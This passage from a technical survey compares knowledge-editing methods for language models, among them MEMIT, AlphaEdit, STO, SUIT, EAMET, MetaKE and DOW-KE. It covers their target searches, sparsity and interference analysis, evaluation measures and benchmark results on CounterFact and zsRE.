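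Before editing, the model's replies agreed with the dataset's answers on about 33% of these questions, and they matched the exact wording on 0.5% of that group. On the other questions, the model predicted 37.6% of the answer's tokens correctly when given the preceding tokens. Some tokens are easy to predict without recalling the fact. For example, "Institute of Technology" is likely to follow "Massachusetts" whatever the question was.

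The paper proposes comparing the edited model with the unedited one instead. One measure is the KL divergence between their next-word predictions. Another is the share of the *k* most probable words that remain among the top *k*. With *k* = 1, this is how often the top word stays the same.

The experiment compared the old and new measures on 2,000 MEMIT edits with different values of λ, the weight that protects old associations in the update. All scores are percentages.

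| λ | CounterFact: right answer beats new answer | CounterFact: top word unchanged | zsRE: answer tokens correct | zsRE: top word unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3 | 100.0 | 38.5 | 100.0 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 39.4 | 82.6 |
| 15,000 | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 42.9 | 29.4 |

On CounterFact, the old score fell by less than three points across this range, while the share of unchanged top words fell by 21 points. On zsRE, the old score was higher after editing than before, even when 71% of the top words had changed. One likely reason is that 2,000 edits in question-and-answer form taught the model to reply with a short answer straight away, as the dataset expects.

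The choice of measure can change which method scores better. On zsRE, AlphaEdit scored higher than MEMIT by the old measure (45.3% against 43.3%), but it left the top word unchanged less often (32.6% against 46.0%). Ranking ten methods by how often they left the top word unchanged gave almost the same order on both datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.97, while the correlation for the older measures averaged only 0.10.

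The new measures detect change well, but they count every change as damage, and some changes may be harmless. If the top word after "Pike Place Market is in" changes from "Seattle" to "downtown", the model may still encode the market's location correctly. The measures also score only the first word of the reply. Their scores follow λ closely, but this is partly by construction, since λ also penalises departures from the unedited model.

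In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) test a wider range of inputs by adding random noise to the starting vectors of the edit prompt's tokens. They run the unedited and edited models on the same noisy input and measure the cosine similarity of their final internal vectors. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-2 XL, efficacy on CounterFact was 99.6%, but the similarity averaged only 0.68.

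This number is hard to interpret as damage, because some of the noisy inputs disturb only the relation and leave the subject's tokens alone. Those inputs may work like rephrasings of the edit prompt, where the model's answer should change. Liu and colleagues also use noisy inputs during editing, penalising changes to the model's predictions for them. The penalty helped with ordinary neighbours when added to AlphaEdit on Llama 3, raising CounterFact specificity from 77.2% to 80.0%, though it lowered generalisation from 91.8% to 90.4%.

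### Sparse Target Optimization

The formula for β describes one edit. When MEMIT makes thousands of edits, their effects on other subjects add up, and the edits can also disturb one another. In *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this interference through the target search.

They write each separate update as Δ = rvᵀ, where r is the shift and v depends only on keys. For two edits a and b, the size of the combined change is

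‖Δₐ + Δ_b‖² = ‖Δₐ‖² + ‖Δ_b‖² + 2⟨Δₐ, Δ_b⟩

The last term is the interaction. It multiplies the matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the results, which simplifies to

⟨Δₐ, Δ_b⟩ = (rₐ · r_b)(vₐ · v_b)

The two updates reinforce each other when their interaction is large and positive, and partly cancel when it is large and negative. If the shifts are perpendicular, the interaction is zero no matter how similar the keys are.

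Penalising rₐ · r_b directly would require the other edits' shifts during each search. Chen and colleagues consider it impractical to optimise many shifts together because of the memory this needs. They instead try to make each shift sparse, meaning that most of its numbers are close to zero, in the hope that different shifts will then use different numbers. Their method, Sparse Target Optimization (STO), adds one term to the search:

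loss = MEMIT's loss + λ₁‖δ‖₁

The ℓ1 norm ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in the shift. MEMIT's loss reportedly already contains a penalty on the shift's squared length.

An ℓ1 penalty can set small numbers in the shift to exactly zero, while a squared penalty only shrinks them. Suppose that without a penalty the search would set one number to 2 and another to 0.3, and that moving either away from that value adds half the squared distance to the loss. A squared penalty of 0.5x² halves both, to 1 and 0.15. An ℓ1 penalty of 0.5|x| subtracts 0.5 from the larger one, leaving 1.5, and sets the smaller one to zero.

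The ℓ1 penalty is also smaller for concentrated shifts than for spread-out ones of the same length. In GPT-J, a shift of length 30 spread evenly over all 4,096 numbers has an ℓ1 norm of 1,920. A shift of the same length spread evenly over 100 numbers has a norm of 300. STO uses a weight of 0.0003 for this model, which makes the penalties 0.58 and 0.09.

The usual search tends to produce spread-out shifts because Adam's first step changes every number by the same amount. The ℓ1 penalty can later shrink changes that contribute little to the new answer, but the search takes so few steps that most of these changes end up near zero rather than exactly zero.

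### Results with 2,000 edits

Chen and colleagues made 2,000 edits in a single batch, using the same layers and weight update as MEMIT. The next table compares the percentage scores of STO and MEMIT. For efficacy and generalisation, the model must generate the exact answer, which is stricter than CounterFact's usual scoring.

| Model | Dataset | Search | Efficacy | Generalisation | Top word unchanged |
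|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | CounterFact | MEMIT | 75.0 | 43.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | CounterFact | STO | 87.6 | 46.3 | 67.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | zsRE | MEMIT | 61.2 | 52.2 | 65.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | zsRE | STO | 84.6 | 69.4 | 71.6 |
| GPT-J | CounterFact | MEMIT | 99.4 | 66.9 | 72.6 |
| GPT-J | CounterFact | STO | 99.5 | 67.8 | 76.6 |
| GPT-J | zsRE | MEMIT | 96.6 | 92.5 | 82.1 |
| GPT-J | zsRE | STO | 89.1 | 92.8 | 87.6 |
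| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | CounterFact | MEMIT | 92.3 | 70.4 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | CounterFact | STO | 99.9 | 71.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | zsRE | MEMIT | 79.5 | 73.5 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | zsRE | STO | 88.9 | 82.6 | 63.8 |

STO preserved more of the model's predictions in every case and usually made the edits more successful. The exception was zsRE on GPT-J, where efficacy fell by 7.5 points. The share of top words left unchanged rose by four to six points on the two older models and by about 28 on Qwen2.5, where ordinary MEMIT had done far more damage.

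On CounterFact with Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit and the MEMIT variants PRUNE and RECT each left the top word unchanged in only 38% to 42% of cases. Using STO's search in AlphaEdit raised AlphaEdit's share from 38.2% to 71.1% and its efficacy from 91.6% to 99.7%. AlphaEdit's weight update stayed the same, so the gain must come from the targets. Two other baselines, WISE and RLEdit, are poor points of comparison because their efficacy in this test was 6.5% and 34.4%.

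With 10,000 CounterFact edits, STO still did better than MEMIT, but the edits badly damaged the model. On Qwen2.5, efficacy was 59.0% with STO and 5.7% with MEMIT, and the top word stayed the same in only 19.7% of cases with STO and 8.2% with MEMIT.

Changing the weight of the ℓ1 penalty gave these results for 2,000 CounterFact edits:

| Model | λ₁ | Efficacy | Generalisation | Top word unchanged |
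|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0 | 75.0 | 43.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.0003 | 95.8 | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.0006 | 93.6 | 53.7 | 65.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.0009 | 87.6 | 46.3 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 92.3 | 70.4 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.0003 | 99.9 | 71.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.0006 | 99.4 | 66.5 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.0009 | 98.3 | 62.0 | 82.8 |

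Above the smallest positive weight, these results show the familiar trade-off, in which a larger weight improves preservation but weakens generalisation. More surprisingly, increasing the weight from zero to 0.0003 on GPT-2 XL raised efficacy by 21 points but hardly changed the share of unchanged top words, and the KL divergence from the unedited model even rose, from 0.85 to 0.97. A light penalty therefore improved the edits on this model without protecting other subjects.

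### From sparsity to less interference

To check whether sparse shifts interact less, Chen and colleagues computed the dot product rₐ · r_b for 500,000 pairs of CounterFact edits on Qwen2.5. The ℓ1 penalty lowered its average absolute value from 541 to 251. The average likelihood loss at the end of the search rose slightly, from 0.0152 to 0.0161, so the targets were no better at producing the new answers. Yet the edited model gave more of those answers, which suggests that the edits interfered less once MEMIT had written them into the same weights.

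But the inner product depends on both length and angle:

rₐ · r_b = ‖rₐ‖ ‖r_b‖ cos θ

Shifts that were 32% shorter would produce the same drop without any change in angle. The paper reports neither the lengths nor the angles, but it shows that the largest numbers in each shift kept about their original size while smaller ones shrank, so the penalty did more than scale the whole vector down. But removing thousands of small numbers can still shorten a vector considerably. Chen and colleagues say that a stronger squared penalty hurts performance but give no figures. Comparing sparse and ordinary shifts of equal length would show how much sparsity itself contributes.

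A simple calculation suggests that sparsity may do little to protect facts about other subjects. Take two random shifts of length 30 in GPT-J. If both use all 4,096 numbers, their inner product is typically about 14 (root mean square). If each uses a random tenth of the numbers, they share only about 41, but each number has to be larger to keep the length at 30, so the typical inner product is still 14. Greater sparsity makes zero overlap more common but makes the remaining overlaps more harmful. Two shifts share less than one active number on average only when each has fewer than about 64.

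Real shifts aren't random. If the usual search adds a similar pattern of small changes to many shifts, removing that pattern would reduce their interaction even if the shifts stayed the same length. This is a plausible explanation for STO's success, and measuring the angles between shifts would test it. Sparsity could also backfire if different edits all relied on the same few numbers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

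It isn't clear that individual numbers in the residual stream are meaningful units. In a model like Qwen2.5, one could rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights to match without changing the function the model computes. The rotation would preserve every inner product between shifts but change which shifts are sparse. For example, rotating the vector (3, 4) to (5, 0) lowers its ℓ1 norm from 7 to 5. Two shifts can also change the same numbers without interacting, as (5, 5) and (5, −5) do, because their inner product is zero.

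Training could still have given some individual numbers a special role, particularly since optimisers like Adam treat each number separately. One could test this by applying a random rotation to the shift before computing the ℓ1 penalty. If STO worked as well with the rotation, its success wouldn't depend on the original coordinates. No such test appears to have been published.

Two edits can affect each other even when their interaction is zero. Suppose each shift has length 30 and the overlap between the keys is 0.1. Edit b then moves subject a's vector by 3 units, whatever the angle between the shifts. If the shifts point in opposite directions, this cancels a tenth of edit a. If they are perpendicular, edit a keeps its full strength, but subject a's vector still moves 3 units sideways. Whether that matters again depends on the later layers.

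The derivation also treats the combined update as the sum of two separate updates. But MEMIT solves for all edits in a batch together, which partly corrects for overlapping keys, so the formula is least accurate for the pairs of edits that would interfere most.

### Choosing directions instead of coordinates

SUIT searches for directions rather than individual coordinates, and each direction can combine all the numbers in the vector. In an example from *SUIT*, the edit changes Chrome's developer from Google to Apple. The method finds one direction that promotes Apple and another that supports Google, then swaps how far the original activation extends along each. If the activation extends 2 units towards Apple and 9 towards Google, the target extends 9 towards Apple and 2 towards Google. When the directions are perpendicular, the swap leaves the vector's length unchanged.

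SUIT also changes the key. It collects the keys of 10,000 subjects and finds the directions that most of them share, such as those that might mark a word as a proper noun. It then removes these shared components from the key used for the edit, which should reduce its overlap with the keys of other subjects.

On neighbourhood prompts, the shared components accounted for 68% of the squared change in the edited layer's output with MEMIT and 81% with AlphaEdit. SUIT reduced this share to 2%.

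The ablation that put SUIT's shift into AlphaEdit also tested the new key, alone and with the shift. The scores are percentages for Llama 3 after 1,000 CounterFact edits, and the specificity test includes only facts that the model got right before editing.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Neighbourhood specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 88.7 | 31.0 |
| With SUIT's shift only | 99.7 | 83.8 | 44.6 |
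| With SUIT's key only | 96.4 | 77.9 | 74.7 |
| With both | 99.7 | 90.3 | 74.2 |

Most of the gain in specificity came from the new key, which reduced β. This protected neighbours more than changing the shift δ did, but the new shift restored the generalisation lost with the new key.

This result applies to other subjects. Other facts about Chrome share its key, so only a different shift could protect them.

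### Matching the shifts to the keys

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *EAMET*, take nearly the opposite approach to STO. They start from what a batch update delivers to each edited subject, which is a mixture of all the shifts:

Δkᵢ = Σⱼ βᵢⱼrⱼ

The weights βᵢⱼ depend on how the keys overlap. Suppose subject i receives 0.8 of its own shift and 0.2 of another subject's. It gets its full shift if the two shifts are identical, but only 0.6 of it if they are opposite. Dai and colleagues therefore want subjects with similar keys to have similar shifts.

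EAMET computes all the keys in advance, then finds the shifts one at a time, saving each result. During each search, it measures how similar the new shift is to those already saved, and penalises differences between this pattern of similarities and the pattern among the corresponding keys. A further term focuses on the subjects with the most similar keys.

Aligned shifts help edited subjects that would otherwise disturb one another, but they could be worse for subjects outside the batch, because the side effects of parallel shifts add up in full there. By STO's measure, the interaction is larger when similar keys get similar shifts.

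The theory behind EAMET is weak. Its main theorem sets an upper limit on the error in the shift each subject receives, but that limit includes a term that is as long as the whole shift when the update delivers the shift in full, so it would not rule out an edit failing completely. The theorem also leaves out the old knowledge that MEMIT is designed to preserve. Without the need to preserve that knowledge, an update could fit 1,000 distinct keys exactly, whatever the directions of their shifts, provided that no key is a linear combination of the others.

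The experiments give the idea some support. On LLaMA2-7B, MEMIT's efficacy fell from 98.5% with 200 edits to 86.8% with 1,000, while the total mismatch between shifts and keys rose from 79 to 554. Most of that rise comes from the larger number of edits, since the mismatch per edit grew only from 0.40 to 0.55. On Deepseek-7B, the mismatch per edit reached 0.56, but efficacy fell by less than two percentage points.

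A comparison within one batch of 200 edits is more convincing. When 50 tokens of other text came before the prompt, LLaMA2-7B gave the new answer 90% of the time for the ten facts with the smallest mismatch and 45% of the time for the ten with the largest. The groups are small, and the facts in them may have differed in other ways.

Dai and colleagues report that EAMET's efficacy was about 90% after 10,000 edits across the six models they tested. Chen and colleagues found that its efficacy was only 10.2% after 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 5.7% for MEMIT and 59.0% for STO. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, they measured 92.0% for EAMET and 92.3% for MEMIT. The studies may have used different settings, and each comes from the developers of a competing method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

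EAMET's procedure also weakens the practical case for using sparsity as a substitute for directly penalising interactions with earlier shifts. A search could include that penalty, since saving 10,000 shifts of 4,096 numbers takes only about 160 megabytes at ordinary precision. Testing it would also show whether perpendicular or aligned shifts work better for subjects with similar keys.

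## Fitting the target to the weight update, and editing without a target

The usual search tests a shift by adding all of it to the subject's vector. The weight update then applies only part of that shift and, in a batch, mixes in parts of other edits' shifts, so the edited model produces a vector that the search never tested. Two methods from 2026 address this mismatch. MetaKE keeps the target vector but adjusts it by testing the weight change it would produce. DOW-KE drops the separate target and optimises the weight changes in several layers together, using the output of the edited model.

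### How MetaKE adjusts the target

MetaKE treats an edit as two nested optimisation problems. The inner problem is the ordinary weight update for a given target. The outer problem is to choose the target that gives the best edited model.

Solving the inner problem through every edited layer for each candidate target would be slow. MetaKE therefore approximates it with AlphaEdit's formula at the highest edited layer. For a target v and a subject with key k,

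Δ(v) = (v − Wk)m, where m = kᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + kkᵀP + I)⁻¹

The row vector m depends only on keys. P removes the directions that are prominent in ordinary keys, and the columns of Kₚ are the keys of earlier edits. Multiplying m by a prompt's key gives the share of the shift that the prompt would receive.

For the Space Needle, the procedure runs like this:

1. Run the usual search, including its KL penalty, to get a starting target.
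2. Compute Δ(v) and run the model as if its weights had already changed.
3. Add three losses: −log P(Paris) on the edit prompt, the KL divergence on "The Space Needle is a", and the squared distance between the current target and the starting one.
4. Compute how this total responds to each number in the target, and move the target slightly to reduce it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 15 rounds, then run the ordinary multi-layer update with the adjusted target.

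Information about the weight update reaches the target in step 4. If G records how the loss responds to each weight, the gradient for the target is

Gmᵀ + 2(v − v_start)

Suppose the update would deliver only half of the shift in the earlier example. The full shift gives Paris a probability of 98%, so the usual search would stop there, but half the shift gives only 27%. MetaKE computes its loss from that 27%, so it keeps changing the target. In a batch, it can also adjust one target to offset the disturbance from another.

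The approximation seems good enough to guide the search. For 100 zsRE edits to GPT-2 XL, *MetaKE* compares the approximate gradient with the exact gradient through all the edited layers. The two gradients pointed in broadly the same direction for 96 edits, and one small step along the approximate gradient reduced the loss by 85% as much as a step along the exact one.

However, the squared-distance term leaves little room to adjust the target. All three losses have a weight of one, so if the first two add up to 4 at the start, moving the target by more than 2 units can't reduce the total, because the distance term alone would exceed 4. Two units is about 7% of a shift of length 30. If the weight update delivers only half the shift, compensating through length alone would require doubling it, so any large improvement would have to come from small changes in direction or from interactions within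 the batch.

### One penalty weight for every edit

*MetaKE* argues that a single KL weight can't suit every edit, because the fraction β of the shift that the update delivers varies between facts. Suppose an edit succeeds only if the delivered part of the shift has length at least s, and that the undelivered part must not be longer than u. The whole shift then has to satisfy

s/β ≤ ‖δ‖ ≤ u/(1 − β)

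With s and u both set to 10, the limits are:

| Fraction delivered | Shortest shift allowed | Longest shift allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 16.7 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 16.7 |

No length works in the last row. The delivered fraction depends on how strongly the subject's key responds to the update (q in an earlier section). Across 500 zsRE edits, q was 49 times as large at the 95th percentile as at the 5th. On CounterFact, it was only four to five times as large.

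This argument has several weaknesses. Any length that works for a delivered fraction of 0.6 also works for 0.8, so differences in β alone don't rule out a shared setting. A conflict arises only if the same KL weight produces very different shift lengths for different facts. The paper assumes that a shift's length is inversely proportional to the KL weight, but the description prompt barely constrains most directions, as the calculation for ROME showed. The paper also assumes the upper limit, but the undelivered part never enters the model's weights, so it isn't obvious why it should do harm.

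The KL-weight experiment described in the section on ROME suggests that the shared setting is a minor problem. Its two groups were the 400 edits with the largest q and the 400 with the smallest. With ordinary AlphaEdit, the best weight was 0.031 for the large-q group and 0.125 for the small-q group, but choosing the weights separately would have raised efficacy by only about half a point over the default of 0.0625.

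At that default, MetaKE raised efficacy from 93.8% to 98.7% in the large-q group and from 94.0% to 98.2% in the other group. A version that left P and the earlier keys out of m reached 96.0% and 96.1%, so about half of the gain came from optimising the target further on a simulated edited model, and the rest came from including the update's constraints.

*MetaKE* also reports that its edits delivered a larger fraction of their shifts than AlphaEdit's did. The formula for a single edit can't explain this, because in it the fraction depends only on the keys, not on the target. The improvement must come from something the formula leaves out, such as interactions between edits in a batch or between layers. If interactions are the cause, MetaKE may partly work the way EAMET is meant to, by finding shifts that disturb one another less.

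### What better targets achieved

The clearest test keeps the weight update the same and changes only the target. The next table gives percentage scores after 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J in batches of 100, with one run per method. The version of EMMET used here is slightly relaxed, so it does not have to match every target exactly.

| Weight update | Target | Efficacy | Generalisation | Neighbourhood specificity |
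|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Usual | 98.10 | 95.78 | 64.08 |
| MEMIT | MetaKE | 99.45 | 97.68 | 74.33 |
| EMMET | Usual | 97.90 | 95.62 | 63.93 |
| EMMET | MetaKE | 99.15 | 97.62 | 71.63 |
| AlphaEdit | Usual | 99.65 | 96.40 | 76.23 |
| AlphaEdit | MetaKE | 99.90 | 98.75 | 76.76 |

On GPT-J, MetaKE's targets raised ordinary MEMIT's specificity by 10 points and AlphaEdit's update raised it by 12, but using both raised it by only 13. The two seem to prevent mostly the same damage. Adding MetaKE to AlphaEdit on GPT-J would therefore improve generalisation but have little effect on specificity. The benefit was larger on GPT-2 XL, where MetaKE raised AlphaEdit's specificity from 66.1% to 72.6%.

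An ablation removed the KL term for the subject's description from the adjustment stage. Specificity fell by only 0.8 points on GPT-J, and efficacy and generalisation barely changed. This tests such a penalty more directly than the comparison of KL weights does. However, the starting search still had its own KL penalty, and the test covered only neighbouring subjects.

Replacing the description prompt with one neighbouring fact improved specificity by a further 0.1 points, and using five neighbours improved it by 0.5. Baghel and colleagues had gained 18 points on GPT-J from a single neighbour. One likely reason is that their search applied the full shift to the neighbour, while MetaKE applies only the small share that the neighbour would receive from the simulated update.

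Another ablation ran the model with the simulated weight change but blocked the gradient through that change, and it scored about the same as AlphaEdit. With the gradient blocked, only the squared-distance term could move the target, and its gradient is zero at the starting target, so the target would never move. This version is effectively AlphaEdit with extra computation, so the similar score is less informative than it looks.

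MetaKE took 1.35 to 1.66 times as long as AlphaEdit and needed up to 21% more memory. On CounterFact with GPT-J, 100 edits took 519 seconds with MetaKE and 363 seconds with AlphaEdit.

*MetaKE* also tested single edits to Llama3-8B on RippleEdits, which includes questions on other facts about the edited subject. MetaKE improved on AlphaEdit there too, so its benefit may extend beyond neighbouring subjects. Some reasoning tests remained very hard, and one score rose only from 6% to 10%.

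### Whether the target causes errors

*DOW-KE* argues more broadly against using a target at all. MEMIT and AlphaEdit assume that each layer produces its assigned part of the shift and that this part reaches the highest edited layer unchanged. With AlphaEdit on Llama3-8B, neither assumption held. After edits to all five layers, the remaining distance to the target was about 33% of the original shift's length.

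Each layer produced roughly half of its assigned shift. By the same calculation as for MEMIT's six layers, this alone would have left about 25% of the intended shift missing after five layers. So the shortfall within layers accounts for roughly three quarters of the measured gap. The rest comes from changes to the shift as it passes through later layers, where attention and the MLPs also turn it away from its intended direction.

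Better targets for the individual layers may not solve this. The method in *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026) finds a target at the lowest edited layer, then runs the model forward to get compatible targets for the layers above, without increasing the total computation. In the DOW-KE experiments, each layer still produced only about half of its share.

This is good evidence that edits miss their targets, but weaker evidence that missing them does harm. AlphaEdit reached about 99% efficacy even though its edits missed their targets, probably because the usual search for a target continues well past the point where the answer changes.

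Another experiment multiplied AlphaEdit's whole update by a constant. Larger updates improved efficacy and generalisation but reduced specificity, and the best overall score came at a factor of 0.9. If the main fault were that updates fall short of their targets, a factor above 1 should have raised the overall score. However, the experiment used the same factor for every edit, and scaling can't correct errors in direction.

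### Optimising the weight changes directly

DOW-KE starts from the fact that the MEMIT and AlphaEdit updates are products of two matrices:

Δ = RB

The columns of R contain the shifts, one for each fact. B depends only on keys and determines which prompts receive each shift. DOW-KE keeps a fixed B in each layer but replaces R with a matrix A, whose numbers it optimises directly. The change to layer l is

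Δˡ = PₒᵤₜˡAˡBˡ

Each step applies the changes to all the edited layers, runs the full model, and computes the loss from its predictions. Gradient descent then adjusts every Aˡ together. If layer 4 produces too little of the shift, gradient descent can compensate in layer 7, so no one has to decide in advance how to divide the shift among the layers.

DOW-KE doesn't replace the KL penalty. Its objective still combines the likelihood of the new answer with a KL term on "{subject} is a", but it measures both on the model with the weight changes in place. The printed objective has no norm cap or length penalty. Restrictions on B and on the output do some of the same work:

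- B ignores the main directions of ordinary keys. A threshold τ sets how much of those keys' squared length the protected directions must cover.
- Pₒᵤₜ removes the main directions of the layer's ordinary outputs from the change.
- Each layer's change has a rank no higher than the number of facts in the batch.

These rules restrict where a change can act and which directions it can use, but they don't limit its size, so even a very large A would satisfy them.

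The changed weights also act on tokens before the last subject token, such as "The" and "Space", so the search could make Paris more likely through its effect at those positions. DOW-KE blocks the direct gradient to A from them. On Llama3-8B, this improved generalisation by 1.0 point but lowered specificity by 1.4.

Although DOW-KE edits without a target, it resembles the older methods because each column of A is still a vector for one fact in one layer. With a single fact and a single layer, the subject receives that column multiplied by a fixed number, apart from the effect of Pₒᵤₜ. If we ignore the effect on other tokens, optimising the column is then almost the same as the usual search, except that it accounts for the delivered fraction. The methods differ more when many facts and layers interact.

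The main text of *DOW-KE* gives no running times. For 100 facts and five layers in Llama3-8B, its search adjusts about 2 million numbers, compared with 410,000 for the usual targets. Each step also passes gradients through four more of the model's 32 layers, down to layer 4 instead of layer 8. This wouldn't make a single step much slower, but the total time depends on the number of steps. The usual searches can run independently on different machines, whereas DOW-KE has to optimise the whole batch together.

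### Where DOW-KE's gains come from

The threshold τ strongly affects specificity. The next table shows results, in per cent, for Llama3-8B on CounterFact without the rule for earlier positions.

| τ | Efficacy | Generalisation | Neighbourhood specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 99.94 | 97.45 | 71.59 |
| 0.5 | 99.93 | 97.12 | 76.98 |
| 0.6 | 99.85 | 95.62 | 80.24 |
| 0.7 | 99.86 | 94.74 | 84.63 |

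Protecting more key directions improved specificity by 13 points and lowered generalisation by less than three points. Removing Pₒᵤₜ lowered specificity by 0.6 to 2.4 points at every threshold.

The ablation gives the best estimate of the effect of dropping the target. AlphaEdit with the same kind of threshold scored 90.1% on generalisation and 77.6% on specificity. Direct optimisation scored 95.6% on generalisation, with its update scaled up by 20% to give a similar specificity of 77.9%. Building the restrictions into the search then raised specificity to 80.2% at the same generalisation.

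So the threshold explains much of DOW-KE's apparent advantage in specificity over standard AlphaEdit, whose specificity was 67.9% in the main comparison. Direct optimisation mainly recovered the generalisation lost under the stricter protection. This is a benefit, but the evidence comes from one model and one dataset, and it doesn't separate the effect of dropping the target from that of optimising all the layers and facts together.

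### Comparing the two methods

Both papers made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 on CounterFact and zsRE, using GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama3-8B. The next table gives CounterFact scores in per cent. The last two rows come from *MetaKE* and the others from *DOW-KE*, which took most of its baseline scores from earlier papers. BLUE, introduced in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, edits only the lowest and highest of the layers usually edited and searches for a separate target in each.

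| Method | GPT-2 XL: generalisation | GPT-2 XL: specificity | GPT-J: generalisation | GPT-J: specificity | Llama3: generalisation | Llama3: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 51.18 | 52.68 | 54.20 | 52.05 | 61.42 | 49.44 |
| MEMIT | 85.82 | 60.50 | 95.50 | 63.64 | 64.65 | 51.56 |
| AlphaEdit | 93.95 | 66.39 | 96.68 | 75.48 | 94.22 | 67.88 |
| BLUE | 96.00 | 76.63 | 97.13 | 75.23 | 97.25 | 75.24 |
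| DOW-KE | 97.25 | 71.86 | 98.48 | 77.96 | 96.64 | 78.86 |
| AlphaEdit (MetaKE's tests) | 94.35 | 66.05 | 96.47 | 76.14 | 86.21 | 77.16 |
| MetaKE | 94.88 | 72.64 | 98.68 | 76.47 | 97.95 | 78.75 |

DOW-KE did far better than ROME, which had collapsed after so many separate updates, and clearly better than MEMIT. Its lead over BLUE was smaller, but BLUE scored higher overall on GPT-2 XL.

The table doesn't show a clear winner between MetaKE and DOW-KE. On GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the two sets of AlphaEdit scores agree closely, so a rough comparison is reasonable. DOW-KE generalised better on GPT-2 XL and had higher specificity on GPT-J, and the other differences on these two models were below one point. On Llama3, the two sets of AlphaEdit scores differ by eight points in generalisation and nine in specificity, much more than MetaKE and DOW-KE differ from each other. The DOW-KE experiments used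 the Instruct version of Llama3, while *MetaKE* specifies only "LLaMA3 (8B)", so the models may not have been the same.

DOW-KE looks stronger than MetaKE on zsRE, and its lead in generalisation is more meaningful than its lead in specificity. For generalisation, it scored 95.3% compared with MetaKE's 91.3% on GPT-2 XL, and 96.8% compared with 92.5% on Llama3. For specificity on GPT-J, it scored 34.6%, compared with 29.7% for MetaKE and about 28.3% for AlphaEdit in both papers. But the unedited model scored only about 27% in Meng and colleagues' tests, so higher specificity after editing can't mean better preservation and may only reflect the dataset's answer format.

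A fair comparison would give both methods the same protected key directions and the same number of gradient steps. It should also test other facts about the edited subject. DOW-KE's restrictions on keys don't protect these facts, because they share the subject's key.

### What a separate target still offers

With a fixed target, the best weight change has an exact formula. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, use this to add edits one at a time and get the same result as editing them all in a single batch. They compute each key and target from the original model, then update the total weight change with

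Δ_new = Δ_old + (r − Δ_old k)kᵀA⁻¹

Here r is the target minus the original output, and A combines the keys of ordinary text with those of all the edits so far (it isn't DOW-KE's matrix A). Subtracting Δ_old k removes what earlier edits already add for this key, so the new edit supplies only the difference. Adding a fact doesn't require repeating the search for the old ones. DOW-KE has no equivalent formula, because its loss depends on the whole network's predictions.

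The weight update can matter a lot over a long series of edits. Ordinary MEMIT typically deteriorated after a few hundred edits made one at a time. With the new update and targets from the usual kind of search, Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer to 91.3% of the edit prompts after 10,000 CounterFact edits. Its accuracy at classifying sentiment was 81.5%, down from 83.0% after the first 1,000 edits.

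Even with this update, generalisation was 54.4% after 1,000 edits and 49.0% after 10,000, so the edits transferred poorly to rephrased prompts from early in the series. Better targets might improve this, as they did in the MetaKE experiments. The exact match with batch editing holds only for a single layer or for layers with independent targets. This excludes MEMIT's usual multi-layer procedure, although Liu and colleagues report that their method still works well with that procedure.

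A target also helps engineers find out why an edit failed. Baghel and colleagues used one to distinguish a poor search from a poor weight update. In DOW-KE, several layers contribute jointly to the edit, so testing one layer's contribution alone would reveal little about the edit. An engineer could still record the subject's vector after the edit, but would have no intended vector to compare it with.
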